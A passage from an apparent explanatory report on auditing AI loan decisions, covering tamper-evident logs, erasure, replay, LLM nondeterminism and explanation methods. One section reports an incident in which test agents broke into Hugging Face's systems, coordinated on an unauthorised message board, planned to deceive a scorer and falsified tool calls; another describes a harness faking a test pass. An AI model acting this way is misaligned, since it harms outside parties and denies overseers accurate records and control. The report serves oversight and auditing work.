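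The harness also needs checking, because it usually writes the log. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the framework. They then built a separate logging program. One part recorded everything that passed between the harness and the model, and another recorded the processes that started and the files that changed. The harness could not write to this ledger and could reach the network only through the logging program. A script compared the ledger with the harness's own record to find entries the harness had omitted or added.

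On 84 runs with rules fixed in advance, the script found 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the unaltered records. In an earlier test on new formats, the rules fixed in advance flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records, and the number fell to 1 only after the researchers added exceptions. An auditor should expect to make similar adjustments for each system. All the runs were short coding tasks, so the figures may not apply to loan decisions.

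The ledger needs both its log of model traffic and its log of processes. In one experiment, the harness changed a failed test to a pass before the result reached the model or the record, so the log of model traffic also showed a pass. The log of processes held the real result and exposed all 11 cases. If the loan agent's harness falsely reported to the model that a debt lookup had found nothing, the bank would likewise need the debt database's own log. The bank could still rewrite a ledger that it runs itself. Comparing the ledger with the model provider's stored copies guards against this, but only if the provider keeps them. Dai and colleagues retrieved such copies for 708 calls, and every one matched their ledger exactly.

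### Privacy and erasure

Storage that prevents forgery also prevents legitimate deletion. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have personal data erased in certain cases, such as when the data are no longer needed for their purpose (*The European Union general data protection regulation*, 2025). The right has exceptions, so a bank that must keep loan records by law may not have to erase them yet. When the bank does have to erase a record, removing it from a hash chain breaks the chain, just as a forger's deletion would.

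The usual answer is to keep the documents in a separate store and only their hashes in the chain. The chain can still be verified after the bank deletes a document, but without the form the bank can no longer tell whether the overtime would have changed the score. Hashing also does little to hide a short value such as a monthly income, because there are fewer than a million plausible amounts in whole euros and a computer can hash them all to find the match. The bank should append a long random number to the value before hashing, and delete that number together with the document.

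Another method is to encrypt the content and later destroy the key. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that controls what agents may do, clears the encrypted content of old entries and logs the clearing as a new entry. Its hashes cover digests and decisions but not the encrypted content, so clearing that content leaves the hash chain intact.

Bindschaedler and colleagues compute a key for each batch from a master secret, and a key for each event from the batch key. An auditor who investigates three events out of a thousand can thus receive three keys and read nothing else. Deriving keys this way complicates erasure, because anyone with the batch key can recompute a deleted event key. The bank would have to re-encrypt everything in the batch that it wants to keep, then destroy the batch key. It would also have to destroy the master secret, which can regenerate the batch key under the paper's formula.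 An independent random key for each applicant would avoid the problem, but the bank would have more keys to manage.

It is an open legal question whether destroying a key counts as erasure. *GDPR-Compliant Use of Blockchain for Secure Usage Logs* (2021) argues that encrypted data is only pseudonymous, so data protection rules still apply. This argument is strongest when a copy of the key may survive or the chain still shows the applicant's number in plain text. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that their method satisfies the GDPR.

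### Logs that companies will not share

The developer of the rented language model may treat its logs as trade secrets and give the bank only a signed pointer of the kind Ojewale and colleagues propose. The bank stores the pointer in the decision record for the refused loan. If the developer later opens its logs to an auditor, the auditor can find the entry and check the signature.

The pointer should include a hash of the entry itself, so that it can prove the entry has not changed since. The developer can then no longer swap the entry for a more convenient one, but it can still lose the entry or refuse to show it. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that a published hash does not make the content behind it available, and that the parties have to arrange access separately. The bank should settle access in its contract with the developer, before any applicant complains.

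## Reconstructing and replaying a past decision

Once the bank has reliable records, it can use them in two ways. Reconstruction means using the records to work out what happened, without rerunning anything. Replay means running the decision again under stated conditions and comparing the result with the records. To reconstruct the refusal, an investigator follows the application number from the payslips to the letter. To replay it, the investigator gives the stored payslips to the same agent with the same instructions and checks whether it leaves out the overtime again.

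If the records are complete and unaltered, a reconstruction can show that the agent left out the overtime on that day. It can't show whether the omission was a one-off, but repeated replays can show how often the agent makes it. Replays don't show what the agent did that day, so the original record may still be correct even if the agent includes the overtime on a second run.

Some parts of the refusal are easy to replay. The rule will give the same result every time, because 0.14 is more than 0.10. The bank also holds the weights of its scoring model, so it can run the stored form through the stored version and should get 0.14 again, apart from tiny rounding differences. This helps check the records. If the result is 0.11, the form, the version or the recorded score is not the one from the day of the refusal. A result of 0.14 is weaker evidence that the records are right, because a different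 version might give the same score. Nobody can replay the loan officer's part, though the officer may remember the case. The agent is the hardest component to replay by machine, because it depends on a language model that the bank rents.

### Why a second run can differ

One cause is sampling, which at a temperature of 1 would make the loan agent include the overtime in about one run in five. At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the most probable token, so there is no random draw. A seed is supposed to repeat the draw, but Khatchadourian warns in *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) that it does not guarantee identical results from a remote service, or even from a program on one's own computer.

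The model may also have changed. A provider can change a model's weights without changing its name, and a customer who sees the expected name in the response cannot check which weights produced the answer. If the provider withdraws the model, the bank can only run a newer one, which shows only what the newer model would do.

Live data changes too. If the applicant has since paid off a debt, even an unchanged agent will fill in the form differently.

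### How other customers' requests affect an answer

Hosted language models often give different answers to the same request even at a temperature of 0. The underlying reason is rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the sum. For example, a computer that keeps three digits rounds 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

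*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, argues that the calculations that produce a language model's output normally don't combine numbers in whatever order a graphics processor finishes adding them. Many engineers have assumed that they do, and that this is why the order varies. Multiplying the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on a graphics processor gives exactly the same result each time.

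The order of addition changes because servers process several customers' requests together in a batch, and the software splits up long sums differently for different batch sizes to use the processor efficiently. The batch size depends on how busy the server is. The bank's agent could therefore fill in a form differently because more customers were using the service at that moment, even though no information passes between customers. The bank cannot record the batch size because it cannot see it.

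These differences are usually too small to matter. But when two tokens are almost equally probable, such as 0.5001 and 0.4999, rounding could reverse their order and change the text. Everything after the changed token may then differ as well.

Thinking Machines sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to an open Qwen model at a temperature of 0. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 went on to say that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York", and the other eight said "New York City".

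The engineers then rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition was the same for every batch size, and all 1,000 texts were identical. The fix made the software slower. In a separate test with a smaller model on one processor, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 55 seconds with the fix, which one improvement cut to 42. The company had not put much work into making the fix faster.

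The fix also assumes the same hardware and software. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of graphics processors can change a model's answers. The effect is especially strong in models that write a long chain of thought, because a small rounding difference early in the chain can lead to a different line of reasoning.

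A bank can install a fix like this itself if it runs an open model on its own servers. If it rents the model, it depends on the provider to install the fix, so before signing the contract it should ask whether the provider will do so and how long the provider will keep the exact version available.

### What to hold fixed and what to compare

The investigator first has to decide what to do about the agent's tool calls. Pang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *DNative-Twin*, propose a system that copies the data around a decision into an isolated environment and replays the decision there. It can handle a tool call in three ways:

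- It returns the response stored on the day. The loan agent gets the applicant's debts as they were, so the replay tests what the agent does with the same information.
- It runs the lookup on a read-only copy of the database, which also tests the lookup.
- It returns a result chosen in advance, such as a timeout, to test how the agent copes.

In each case, the replay has no power to act outside the isolated environment, so the applicant does not get a second refusal letter.

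Stored responses work only while the agent makes the same queries as in the original run. If it looks up an employer it did not look up the first time, there is no stored response, and the investigator needs a rule for how to proceed. Khatchadourian also advises resetting the data between runs if the agent can change it.

The investigator then has to decide what counts as the same result. Khatchadourian distinguishes five levels of comparison, shown here with examples from the loan case.

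| What the bank compares | A difference it could find |
|---|---|
| Final decision | The second run ends in an approval |
| Which tools the agent called | The second run never looks up the debts |
| Order and number of calls | The agent fetches the income guideline after filling in the form |
| Calls and their inputs | The debt lookup uses another customer's number |
| Calls, inputs and results | The same lookup returns a different list of debts |

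Two runs that match in their calls and inputs also match in the order of the calls and in which tools they used. The decision has to be compared separately, because two runs can call the same tools in the same order and still reach different decisions.

### How often financial agents repeat themselves

Khatchadourian, of IBM, measured this on two invented tasks with simulated tools and 50 cases each. In one, an agent decides whether to dismiss, investigate or escalate a transaction alert. In the other, called DataOps, it decides whether to repair, escalate or quarantine faulty data. He analysed 2,957 runs from 12 model-task combinations, with eight runs per case for local models and three for hosted ones.

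Claude Sonnet 4, a hosted model, reached the same decision in all three runs on 84% of the DataOps cases, but called the same tools in the same order on only 26%. Some of this variation is harmless, such as making two independent lookups in a different order, but on 44% of the cases the runs did not all use the same set of tools. In one case, a trade had a negative price and all three runs ended in quarantine. Only the first run recorded a call to escalate the case to a person, a difference that in a real bank could determine whether anyone reviewed the trade.

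On three of the transaction alerts, the open model GPT-OSS 20B used the same tools in the same order in all eight runs but did not always reach the same decision.

Such figures depend heavily on the number of runs. If an agent gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, and the runs are independent, the chance that all k runs agree is 0.9ᵏ + 0.1ᵏ. This is 73% for three runs and about 43% for eight. For the loan agent, with its probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the chance is 52% for three runs and 17% for eight. Three matching replays are therefore weak evidence that an agent is consistent.

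Khatchadourian first posted the study in January 2026 and has since removed a third task because its totals and labels were inconsistent. The 84% figure is uncertain because the software entered a default when it could not find a valid decision in the model's answer, and the records do not show when this happened. For DataOps, the default was quarantine. A later study, *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026), reports that quarantine was Claude Sonnet 4's most common decision on 49 of the 50 DataOps cases, but nobody can tell how many of those decisions came from the model.

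The logs also listed a temperature of 0 for the Claude models, although the software never sent that setting, so the models ran at the provider's default. A bank could make the same mistake if it copied the settings for its decision record from a configuration file. It should instead copy them from the request its software sent.

*DFAH-Bench* fixes some of these problems. On 23 July 2026, Khatchadourian ran two newer hosted models three times on each of the 100 cases. This time, the software rejected unreadable answers instead of entering a default, and it stored the inputs and results of every tool call.

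| Model | Same decision | Same tools in the same order | Same tools, inputs and results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 95.1% | 69.4% | 51.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94.2% | 66.9% | 45.0% |

These percentages use a more lenient measure, the average share of runs that match the most common result for a case. A case with three runs that all give different results still scores 33%. The Claude Sonnet 4 runs that scored 84% in the first study score 94.7% on this measure, so a bank that reads such a figure needs to know which measure it uses.

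Storing the inputs revealed differences that were not visible from the tool names alone. In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 called the same four tools in the same order in all three runs and escalated each time, but it searched the history of earlier fixes with different words. The first search found nothing, while the other two found an entry about 50 similar cases that had ended in escalation. The first run therefore reached the same decision with less evidence. The loan agent could likewise miss the income guideline by searching with different words.

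The figures for full paths count any difference in wording, such as in the reason the agent typed when it escalated a case. No independent expert judged which runs were correct, so the figures are not error rates. The requests used the default temperature, so ordinary sampling may explain much of the variation. Khatchadourian excluded 30 of the 600 runs because ten records were incomplete or invalid, which left one combination of model and task one case short of the planned minimum.

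Results were much more stable on a simpler task, in which two small models running locally had to make the same four lookups in every case and then compare the records. Over eight runs per case, they repeated the decision, the lookups and the final text exactly in every case with usable records. This suggests that a bank can make its agent's decisions easier to replay by giving it fixed steps. However, both the models and the task differed from those in the other test, so the greater stability could be due to either or both.

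### When every run agrees and something is still wrong

In September 2026, Khatchadourian tested whether agreement between runs would reveal entries missing from their records. He ran two local models three times on eight small bookkeeping cases, and all the runs of each case agreed completely. He then deleted the first tool call from every record in one set of copies and all the tool calls in another. The records still agreed completely, because the same entries were missing from every record of a case.

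Checking for required tools exposed the deletions in only half of the 48 runs, because the tools were optional in the other half. Comparing the records with a separate list kept by the code that ran the tools exposed every deletion. The same program produced both the list and the records, so they could share some omissions. The independent ledger that Dai and colleagues built would be safer.

Agents can also repeat a mistake. One of the two models had to escalate any difference of 1,000 cents or more, but in all three runs of one case it chose to investigate a 2,000-cent difference rather than escalate it. Khatchadourian found the same problem when he compared two AI checkers that decide whether a banking agent may carry out an action. He gave them 108 invented situations with written rules, three times each. One checker repeated its answers more often than the other (98.7% agreement against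 93.1%) but followed the rules less often (54.5% of answers against 82.6%). It was wrong all three times in 46 situations, compared with nine for the other checker.

If the bank replays the refusal 100 times and gets 100 refusals, it knows that the system's behaviour repeats under those conditions, but not whether the refusal was right or why the agent leaves out the overtime.

The bank can learn more by changing one condition at a time, as Khatchadourian recommends. An audit trail alone cannot show whether an edit to the agent's instructions caused the omission. To find out, the bank could run the stored payslips 100 times with the old instructions and 100 times with the new ones. If the agent left out the overtime 5 times with the old instructions and 80 times with the new ones, the edit made the omission much more likely. The bank would still not know how the new wording had this effect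 inside the model, and the agent might have left out this applicant's overtime even with the old instructions.

### Deciding which differences matter

A replay of a long process can differ from the original in dozens of ways, most of them trivial. Pang and colleagues try to identify the important ones by storing each decision as a graph that links the documents, rules, tool calls, people and grants of authority behind it. In their example, an agent twice recommends approving a purchase, and a comparison of the two outputs would find no difference. The first time, the agent has read a current warning about the supplier, the budget check has succeeded, and an authorised manager receives the recommendation. The second time, the warning is out of date, the budget check has timed out, and the approval comes from an informal override.

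The graph stores the agent's recommendation and the decision that puts it into effect as separate nodes, and links the decision to a person or program that had valid authority at the time. In the loan case, the rule's mark and the officer's confirmation would therefore be stored separately, and an investigator could see if the confirmation was missing.

The software compares the graphs of two runs and classifies each difference. Fetching two independent documents in a different order is benign. A change to a rule or to the evidence behind the decision can be material, and skipping a mandatory review is critical. If the records are insufficient to classify a difference, the software marks it as unresolved.

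Pang and colleagues tested the classification on 300 examples that they built from a public log of administrative cases. The correct answer for 90 of these was "unresolved". With the graph alone, the software classed all 90 as benign. It correctly classed 60 as unresolved once it also had the stored conditions of the replay, and all 90 once it had the results of further checks. A graph may therefore look reassuring because it has no entry for a failed lookup. The test favoured the system because its developers wrote both the examples and the rules. It also contained no critical differences. The public log did not contain any language-model agents, so the researchers added those details themselves.

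Existing records may not be good enough for a replay. In *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*, Solozobov (2026) extends his earlier scheme for scoring traces to agent safety tests. Two tests can both report that an agent blocked an attack, even if one stored the agent's permissions and tool calls and the other stored little more than the result. His metric scores whether the stored evidence is enough to reconstruct the decision behind the reported result. It covers eight properties, including what the agent did, what it had permission to do, what a monitoring system detected and whether the decision could be replayed.

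Solozobov scored four sets of records that looked similar. Their scores ranged from 0.458 to 0.833 on a scale from 0 to 1, and none of the traces he scored met the conditions for a replay. He did not attempt any replays and included only one real testing framework, so the result does not show how common the problem is. Even so, the bank should try a replay soon after it installs the system, while it can still add a missing field.

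### An investigation without a replay

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer security tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research to investigate. They spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs the incident from records. The researchers could not replay it, because about 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had since deactivated and encrypted.

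The researchers worked mainly from a copy of an unauthorised message board, where the agents had left more than 70,000 messages and files, and from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and chains of thought. By matching messages with the agents that wrote and read them, they established much of what had happened. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The researchers also put the main events in order and identified the tasks that OpenAI had given the agents.

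The records had gaps. The transcripts did not contain times for individual actions, so the researchers estimated them and checked the method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. They also traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the transcripts, and concluded that they had transcripts for a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. About 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that the agents had falsified. The ones the researchers found were small, obvious tests, but METR cannot rule out that it missed ones that were harder to spot. Many agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. METR thinks an outside process probably stopped them, but does not know why.

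Three people could not read all the material, so they left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes and often accepted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. METR found no case in which the model lied about the transcripts, but says it might have missed one.

METR is more cautious about motive than about the sequence of events. It writes that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" a wish to understand the scorer, the program that graded the tests, rather than to steal the answers. There is good evidence for this. Many agents had concluded that their tasks were impossible, so the answers would have been of little use, and their messages were full of plans to deceive the scorer. The agents believed the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had solved the tasks, although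 OpenAI had not set up such a check.

However, most of this evidence is text that the agents wrote, and a chain of thought may not match the process that produced an action. If OpenAI restored the model, researchers could rerun the tests in a sealed environment and see whether the agents attacked a copy of the same target. They could also tell the agents that nobody would check their transcripts, and see whether fewer joined in. A second attack under the original conditions would show that the first was not a fluke, but researchers would still have to infer the motive from what the agents wrote and did.

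## Explaining an output from outside the model

To find out why the applicant's score of 0.14 is so high, the bank can change entries in the form, run it through the scoring model again, and see how the score changes. An output explanation relies only on inputs and outputs, so the bank can produce one for any model it can query often enough, even if it has never seen the model's weights.

Two main types of explanation work from outside the model. A feature attribution assigns each input a share of the result. A counterfactual explanation identifies a change in the input that would have changed the result, such as €400 more income a month.

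### Dividing the score among the inputs

The best-known attribution method comes from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a group's winnings among players who contributed different amounts. SHAP, a widely used family of methods, applies this idea to machine learning models. For a loan score, the inputs take the place of the players.

Suppose the score depends on only two inputs, income and missed payments on earlier debts. (The numbers in this example are invented.) The calculation needs the expected score when the bank knows neither input, only one, or both. A model can't run on a form with gaps, so the software fills each gap with values from other applicants, called the reference group, then runs the model on every completed form and averages the scores. The table shows the results for two reference groups: everyone who applied, and recently accepted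 applicants who only just passed.

| Inputs taken from the applicant's form | Expected score, all applicants | Expected score, recently accepted applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Income | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Missed payments | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Both | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The average score across all applicants is 0.06. Adding her income first raises the expected score to 0.08, a rise of 0.02. Adding it after the missed payments raises the score from 0.10 to 0.14, a rise of 0.04. Neither order is more correct, so the Shapley value of her income is the average of the two rises, 0.03. The missed payments add 0.04 if they come first and 0.06 if they come second, so their Shapley value is 0.05. The two values add up to 0.08, the difference between her score of 0.14 and the average of 0.06.

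For any number of inputs d, the share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

as Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, give it. S is a set of inputs that does not contain i, |S| is the number of inputs in it, and v(S) is the expected score when the bank knows only the inputs in S. The sum covers every such set, including the empty one. The fraction is the proportion of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs it is always 1/2.

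When the applicant is compared with the recently accepted applicants, income gets (0.03 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.035 and missed payments get (0.01 + 0.02) / 2 = 0.015. The model and the applicant are the same, but the main reason for her score has changed from missed payments to income. The recently accepted applicants had missed about as many payments as she had, but earned more.

*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) reports the same effect in simulated credit data. One declined applicant had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of the limit on her credit cards and other revolving credit. When she was compared with a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed, the delinquency made the largest contribution. Her credit use made the largest contribution when the comparison was with passing applicants whose payment histories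 were more like hers, and who used 27% of their revolving credit on average. Shapley's rule does not determine which comparison a bank should use.

*Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) argues for choosing the reference group according to the question being asked. If the applicant wants to know why other people got a loan and she didn't, the accepted applicants are the natural group. If a risk manager wants to know why she looks riskier than the average applicant, all applicants are a better group. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) adds that data in tables rarely has a neutral reference point, so filling the gaps with zeros, averages or medians still involves choosing a reference point.

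*RelShap* (2026) reports that using the training data or the full dataset as the reference makes a negligible difference, as long as both have the same distribution. But accepted applicants have a different distribution from all applicants, because the bank selected the accepted ones by their scores.

Another choice arises when inputs are correlated. If people with low incomes tend to miss more payments, the software can take a replacement value for missed payments from anyone in the group, or only from people who earn about as much as the applicant. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, explain that the two approaches agree only when the inputs are statistically independent. Drawing from the whole group is easier, but can produce forms that no real person would submit.

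None of these choices would reveal that the agent left out the applicant's overtime, because the calculation takes the income on the form as given. The share assigned to her income also does not predict the effect of a correction. That share is 0.03 or 0.035, but entering the overtime would lower her score by 0.05, from 0.14 to 0.09.

### Why a second calculation can give different reasons

Each additional input doubles the number of input sets. Twenty inputs produce more than a million sets, and the software has to run the model on each of them for every member of the reference group. Most SHAP programs that work with any type of model therefore use random samples, so two calculations for the same applicant can differ.

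Hwang and colleagues measured this on several datasets, including Give Me Some Credit, which covers 45,000 borrowers. They kept the model fixed and repeated the calculation five times, with a new sample of 100 reference records each time. For one neural network, two runs on the same borrower gave different main reasons in 42.9% of comparisons. An improved sampling method reduced this to 32.0%. On two much smaller datasets, the usual main reason ranked first in about 96% to 97% of runs. Confident predictions did not guarantee stable explanations, because a model can assign a high probability to refusal while several inputs have almost equal shares.

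Summarising the reference group as a few typical records greatly reduced the differences between runs, but the top three reasons then often differed from those based on the full group. Hwang and colleagues recommend running the calculation several times and reporting how much the ranking varies.

Another solution is to group related inputs. Sudjianto and Burakov combine credit limit, balance and credit use into one block, because any two of them determine the third. Six blocks give only 64 possible sets of blocks, so they can compute the shares exactly for each reference record. The result is less specific, because a large share for revolving credit doesn't show whether the problem is a high balance or a low limit.

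### LIME and the disagreement between methods

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) creates many variations of the applicant's form, runs the scoring model on each, and fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving more weight to the variations closest to the original. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. They might show that near this applicant's values, each extra €100 of income lowers the score by 0.01. LIME also samples at random, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) found it less stable than SHAP in its tests.

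LIME estimates how the score changes near the applicant's values, while SHAP assigns each input a share of the difference between her score and a reference group's average score. If the score rises steeply with income at salaries far below hers but barely changes near hers, the two methods can rank income very differently even when both work correctly. Sarpong and Commey trace many such disagreements to five choices that users rarely see, including the reference, the meaning of a missing input and what counts as a nearby case. People can also manipulate a model or its reference data to make these explanations misleading.

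Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, the best-known study of these disagreements. Of the 25, 21 had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. One described a loan refusal for which one method counted a bankruptcy towards the refusal and another counted it against. The researchers then compared LIME, a version of SHAP and four methods that use the model's weights to calculate how fast the output changes with each input. On a neural network that predicted reoffending from seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in broadly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was stronger on a credit dataset with 20 inputs. However, LIME and SHAP largely agreed about which regions of an image mattered.

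In the study's online survey, 86% of responses indicated that people either settled disagreements with an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know how to settle them.

More recent work has found that explanations can disagree even when the method stays the same. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) made 93,510 comparisons on 24 datasets between models that gave the same predictions. Tree-based and linear models still received systematically different attributions from both SHAP and LIME. Two models can agree on every real applicant but differ on the artificial forms that these methods create. If the bank replaced its scoring model with one that made the same decisions, the reasons it gave to refused applicants might therefore change.

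### Many counterfactuals for one refusal

A counterfactual explanation needs no reference group and is easy to check. If the bank says that €400 more a month would have been enough, anyone with access to the model can enter the higher income and see whether the score falls to 0.10.

But there are usually many such changes. Suppose that any of these would bring the score down to exactly 0.10:

- €400 more income a month
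- two fewer missed payments
- €150 more income a month and one fewer missed payment

Software typically selects the smallest change, so someone has to decide how many euros count as much as one missed payment. All three explanations are true, and this decision determines which one the software gives. At €100 per missed payment, the changes to income, missed payments and the combination have sizes 4, 2 and 2.5, so the software selects missed payments. At €200 the sizes are 2, 2 and 1.75, and it selects the combination. At €300 they are about 1.3, 2 and 1.5, and it selects income.

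The bank's developers make this decision, usually long before the applicant applies. They also decide which inputs may change (her age shouldn't, since she can't alter it) and how many alternatives she sees. The bank might prefer an explanation that reveals little about the model, while she would want the one she can act on soonest. She can't undo a missed payment, for example, but she could perhaps work more hours. If the bank shows her only one counterfactual, she can't know about the others.

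The advice to earn €400 more would be absurd, because her overtime already brings in more than that. The counterfactual describes how the scoring model responds to the form. To explain the whole system, the bank would have to change the payslip and run the agent as well as the scoring model, and the agent might leave out the extra income again. Some changes that would have led to an approval, such as restoring the previous limit of 0.15, are not in the application.

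### What an explanation service has to store

Suppose the applicant complains a year later, and the bank calculates an attribution using its current scoring model and the people it has accepted since. The result may look convincing, but it explains a different model's score against a different group. A service that produces explanations therefore has to fix and record three things for each decision: the model version, the reference data and the method. The method includes the software version, the number of samples, how the software fills gaps and any grouping of inputs. For counterfactuals, it also includes how many euros count as equivalent to one missed payment.

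The bank can calculate the explanation when it makes the decision and store it with the decision record. In one of Hwang and colleagues' tests, explanations for 9,000 cases took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds each. That is practical for loans, though five runs per applicant would take five times as much computing.

Alternatively, the bank can calculate the explanation only when someone asks for it. To do so, it must keep the exact form, a working copy of the model and copies of the reference records. Those records describe other people, who may have a right to have them erased, and the bank cannot repeat the calculation without the records. Storing the random seed does not always help either. Hwang and colleagues found that one seed setting in the SHAP software they used had no effect when the software sampled the sets of inputs. For refusals, which people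 are likely to dispute, it seems safer to calculate the explanation immediately and also keep everything needed to repeat the calculation, so that an auditor can check it or ask for a different comparison.

### The X-SYS architecture

*X-SYS* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reference architecture, or general blueprint, with five components for systems that let people explore explanations. Its aims are scalability, traceability, adaptability and responsiveness. Traceability means being able to reconstruct which model, data and settings produced an explanation. Adaptability means that developers can add a new method without rebuilding the rest of the system.

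| Component | What it would do in the loan case |
|---|---|
| User interface services | Show the loan officer the reasons for the score and let him try a different income |
| Explanation services | Calculate the Shapley values or search for counterfactuals |
| Model services | Run a specified version of the scoring model |
| Data services | Store versions of the form, the reference group and past explanations |
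| Orchestration and governance | Pass requests between the others, check access rights, keep the audit log |

If the officer asks why the score is 0.14, his screen sends a request to the orchestration component, which checks that he may see the file and looks for a stored explanation. If there isn't one, it calls the explanation service, which needs the reference group from the data services and many scores from the model services. The data services then store the result with the versions used.

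The components communicate through fixed message formats, so the bank could replace SHAP with another method without changing the officer's screen. Access control lets developers inspect the model while the applicant sees only a selected explanation, although the bank again makes the selection.

Thorough calculations make a system less responsive. Labarta and colleagues cite research showing that people lose their train of thought if a system takes longer than about a second, and a ten-second SHAP calculation is well over that. They propose doing the slow work in advance and only looking up or adjusting results while the user waits. This works for explaining the original score but less well when the officer types in an income that nobody anticipated, though calculating a single new score takes little time.

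The researchers built one system on this blueprint, SemanticLens, which lets users search and adjust the internal components of models that process images. In their sample code, a search request specifies the network and the search model but has no separate field for a version or for reference data, so a bank would have to add both. The researchers acknowledge that they have not tested the blueprint in other domains, measured how well it meets its four aims or shown that it helps designers. The blueprint is useful mainly as a list of jobs that somebody in the bank has to do.

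### When the input is a stack of documents

The scoring model reads a short form, but the loan agent reads instructions, payslips, bank statements and a guideline on income, and it is unclear what should count as one input. If each word counts, there may be thousands of inputs, and removing one can turn a sentence into nonsense or reverse its meaning. Nothing obvious can fill the gap the way an average applicant's values can on a form. Krishna and colleagues found that explanation methods disagreed much more on text than on tables, even for a small model that sorted news stories by topic. In most of their comparisons of two methods' 11 most important words, fewer than one in ten words had the same rank.

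An agent's output is also harder to handle because it consists of text and tool calls instead of a score. The bank first has to turn the question into something it can measure, such as how often the agent includes the overtime.

The bank can then treat whole passages as inputs. With four blocks (the instructions on income, the guideline, the payslips and the bank statements), there are 16 possible combinations, so running each one 50 times takes 800 runs. Suppose the agent includes the overtime in 20% of runs when it has all four blocks, and in 90% when the bank removes the guideline. The guideline is then probably the place to look for the error. Removing the payslips would be less informative, because the agent might search for other documents and end up doing a different task.

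### Inferring what a model weighs from its decisions

Another approach is to study many decisions at once. *Whose Alignment?* (Weller and Barkett, 2026) presents CALM, a method adapted from a technique that psychologists developed for human judges. The researchers give a language model hundreds of cases described by the same list of features and record its decisions. They then fit a logistic regression, a formula that gives each feature a weight and predicts the decision from the weighted sum. The weights estimate how much each feature mattered to the model's decisions overall.

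The same procedure gives a set of weights for an organisation's past decisions. CALM compares the two sets with cosine similarity, which is 1 if the weights have the same proportions, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

Weller and Barkett first used 1,000 European Court of Human Rights judgments on the right to a fair trial, each described by 45 yes-or-no features. The similarity between the court's weights on these features and those of ten language models ranged from −0.21 to 0.84. Models whose weights were closer to the court's also predicted its judgments better. Describing the court's weights in the prompt raised the similarity for GPT-5.4-nano, the lowest-scoring model, by 0.91.

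The second test used German credit data from the 1990s. The similarity for five models was between −0.25 and 0.06. On a sample with equal numbers of good and bad risks, the models were right in only 44% to 54% of cases, close to guessing, while a regression on the same features reached 71.5%. DeepSeek-v3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini had similar accuracy, but DeepSeek-v3.2 classed 5.5% of applicants as good risks and GPT-5.4-mini classed 68%. A bank that looked only at accuracy would miss this difference, though it could find it without CALM by counting approvals.

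When the prompt described the historical weights, the models gave more weight to features such as the length of the loan. But four of the five gave less weight to a protected characteristic, whether the applicant was a foreign worker, and the fifth gave it the same weight as before. Weller and Barkett suggest that the models may have resisted discrimination, but they can't rule out that the models are generally unable to adopt a bank's policy.

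It is also unclear what the models were compared with. Weller and Barkett treat the labels in the credit data as the bank's decisions, whereas Krishna and colleagues describe them as the applicants' credit risk. If the labels record who turned out to be a good risk, the weights show what predicted repayment rather than what the credit officers cared about.

CALM would not explain the refusal of one loan. Its weights describe a pattern across many cases. Because its formula gives each feature a single weight, it cannot represent a feature that matters only in combination with another. It also needs a fixed list of features, and the credit models received tidy profiles instead of payslips. The bank could still use it to check its agent for unwanted patterns, or to study its loan officers. If the rule's red mark alone predicts almost every confirmation, the officers may be adding little to the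 decision.

### Behaviour and mechanism

An attribution identifies the inputs that mattered to an output but leaves out everything between them. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, take a faithful explanation to be one that accurately reflects the model's behaviour for a particular input. They argue that this requirement is incomplete because a list of important inputs is ambiguous. It could mean that the score depends on those inputs, or that those inputs alone are enough to produce the score.

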